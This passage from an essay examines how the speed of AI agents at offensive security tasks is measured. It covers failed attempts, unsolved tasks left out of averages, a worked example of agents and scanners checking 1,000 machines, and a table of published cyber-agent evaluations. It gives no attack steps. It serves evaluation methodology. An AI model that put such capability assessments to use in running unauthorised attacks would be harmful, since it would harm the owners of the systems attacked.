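The gap widens if failures take longer than successes, as they often do when an agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. If a successful attempt takes three hours and a failed one runs for ten, the expected time is

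3 + 10 × (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 26 hours

Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten started together have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success within three hours (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But that means paying for ten attempts, compared with an average of 3.3 when they run one after another until one succeeds.

T/p also assumes that every task is solvable. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its overall success rate was roughly 50 per cent, which would suggest an average of two attempts per task, but the tasks it never solved might remain unsolved after many more attempts.

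Tasks that an agent never solves have no solve time, so they easily drop out of a comparison. Suppose people solve ten easy tasks in 30 minutes each and ten hard ones in five hours each, an average of 165 minutes. The agent solves the easy tasks in five minutes each and fails all the hard ones. Comparing average times for solved tasks makes the agent look 33 times as fast (165 ÷ 5), but on the ten tasks that both solved, it was six times as fast (30 ÷ 5).

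The results of *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges in attacking AI systems, have this problem. Agents solved challenges in minutes that took people hours or days on average, but no agent solved either of two challenges that took people more than 2,000 hours. Three models solved a challenge that took people 1,296 hours on average, each in 10 per cent of attempts. Counting the failures wouldn't remove the agents' lead on that challenge, because ten attempts of a few minutes each would still take far less than 1,296 hours.

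The human figure is a bigger problem. It equals 54 full days, or about 32 working weeks of 40 hours. Few people would work that long on a puzzle, so the figure probably includes time they spent sleeping and doing other things.

Contest results need the same care. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) says that an agent called CAI solved challenges "37% faster than elite human teams". CAI won one of the contests it entered with 41 of 45 flags, so an average of its solve times there would leave out the four it didn't capture.

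METR's human times have a similar flaw because they leave out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) included those attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the tasks were harder for people than METR had assumed. This raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

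### A thousand machines

A single time isn't enough to describe the result when there are many targets. METR's time horizons don't cover this kind of work, because METR would count checking a thousand machines as a short task repeated a thousand times rather than as a long task.

Suppose an organisation wants to find weaknesses in 1,000 of its own machines and can test 50 at a time, which makes 20 batches. A scanner takes two minutes per machine and finds a weakness on 10 per cent of them. An agent takes three hours per machine and finds a weakness on 30 per cent. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the weak machines are spread evenly.

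| Time since the start | Weak machines found by the scanner | Weak machines found by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 100 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 100 | 30 |
| 20 hours | 100 | about 100 |
| 60 hours | 100 | 300 |

Whether the scanner or the agent is faster depends on the deadline. The scanner finishes in 40 minutes and finds nothing more after that. It is faster if attackers are likely to start exploiting a new flaw this afternoon, but if the organisation has until the end of the week, the agent finds three times as many weak machines as the scanner.

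Using both may be better still. If the agent would find everything the scanner finds, the organisation can scan first and give the agent only the other 900 machines. It then has 100 results after 40 minutes and all 300 after about 55 hours, five hours sooner than with the agent alone.

False alarms can change the picture again. Suppose the scanner wrongly flags 50 machines and the agent 100, and one engineer needs 15 minutes to check each report:

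- scanner: 150 × 15 minutes = 37.5 hours
- agent: 400 × 15 minutes = 100 hours

The scanner finishes in 40 minutes, but the organisation waits most of a working week for a list it can trust. The agent's results take two and a half working weeks to check, so a faster model would hardly help. A fair test would therefore report how many weaknesses had been confirmed at each point in time, and readers could then look up the number for the deadline that applies to them.

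### How the published tests compare

A dash in the table means that the requirement doesn't apply.

| Test | Agent compared with | Times published | Failures counted | False alarms counted | Equal budgets | Active defence | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, published flaws | scanner and attack toolkit | no | yes | no | no | no | 5 per flaw |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | fuzzing alone, tested later | yes | yes | partly | similar time | – | 1 final, 3 fuzzing runs |
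| Groß, V8 | fuzzer | no | partly | yes | no | – | one six-month period |
| Lin and colleagues, university network | ten professionals | yes | yes | yes | same hours, different cost | held back | 1 per agent version |
| AISI, Zero Energy | other models | yes | yes | – | cost published | automatic only | 12 per Astra model |
| Guan and colleagues, worm | nothing | yes | yes | – | – | no | 15 |
| *Cybersecurity AI* | other agents | 15-minute limit | yes | – | same time | yes | 46 |
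| Bono, suspicious emails | analysts without the agent | yes | yes | yes | – | no | 167 analysts |

None of these tests timed an agent, a conventional tool and a person on the same task. Lin and colleagues came closest to such a comparison with people, and Groß came closest with conventional tools. The tests with the most repeats mostly compared agents with one another or made no comparison, probably because restarting a virtual network costs far less than hiring another professional.

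AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one where the attacker already has a foothold. That would separate the time an agent needs to break in from the time it needs to move around inside, which is the part breakout time measures.

The training company Hack The Box has built a cyber range where agents and people work side by side, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*. AI News reports that agents solved 19 of 20 basic challenges in an earlier contest between AI and people, but that count doesn't show how long the agents took.

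Neither plan mentions a comparison with conventional automation, which would be the easiest improvement. AISI already has the network and the agents' times, so it could run a scanner and a scripted attack tool such as Caldera on Zero Energy from the same starting points, and publish how far each got and when it stopped.
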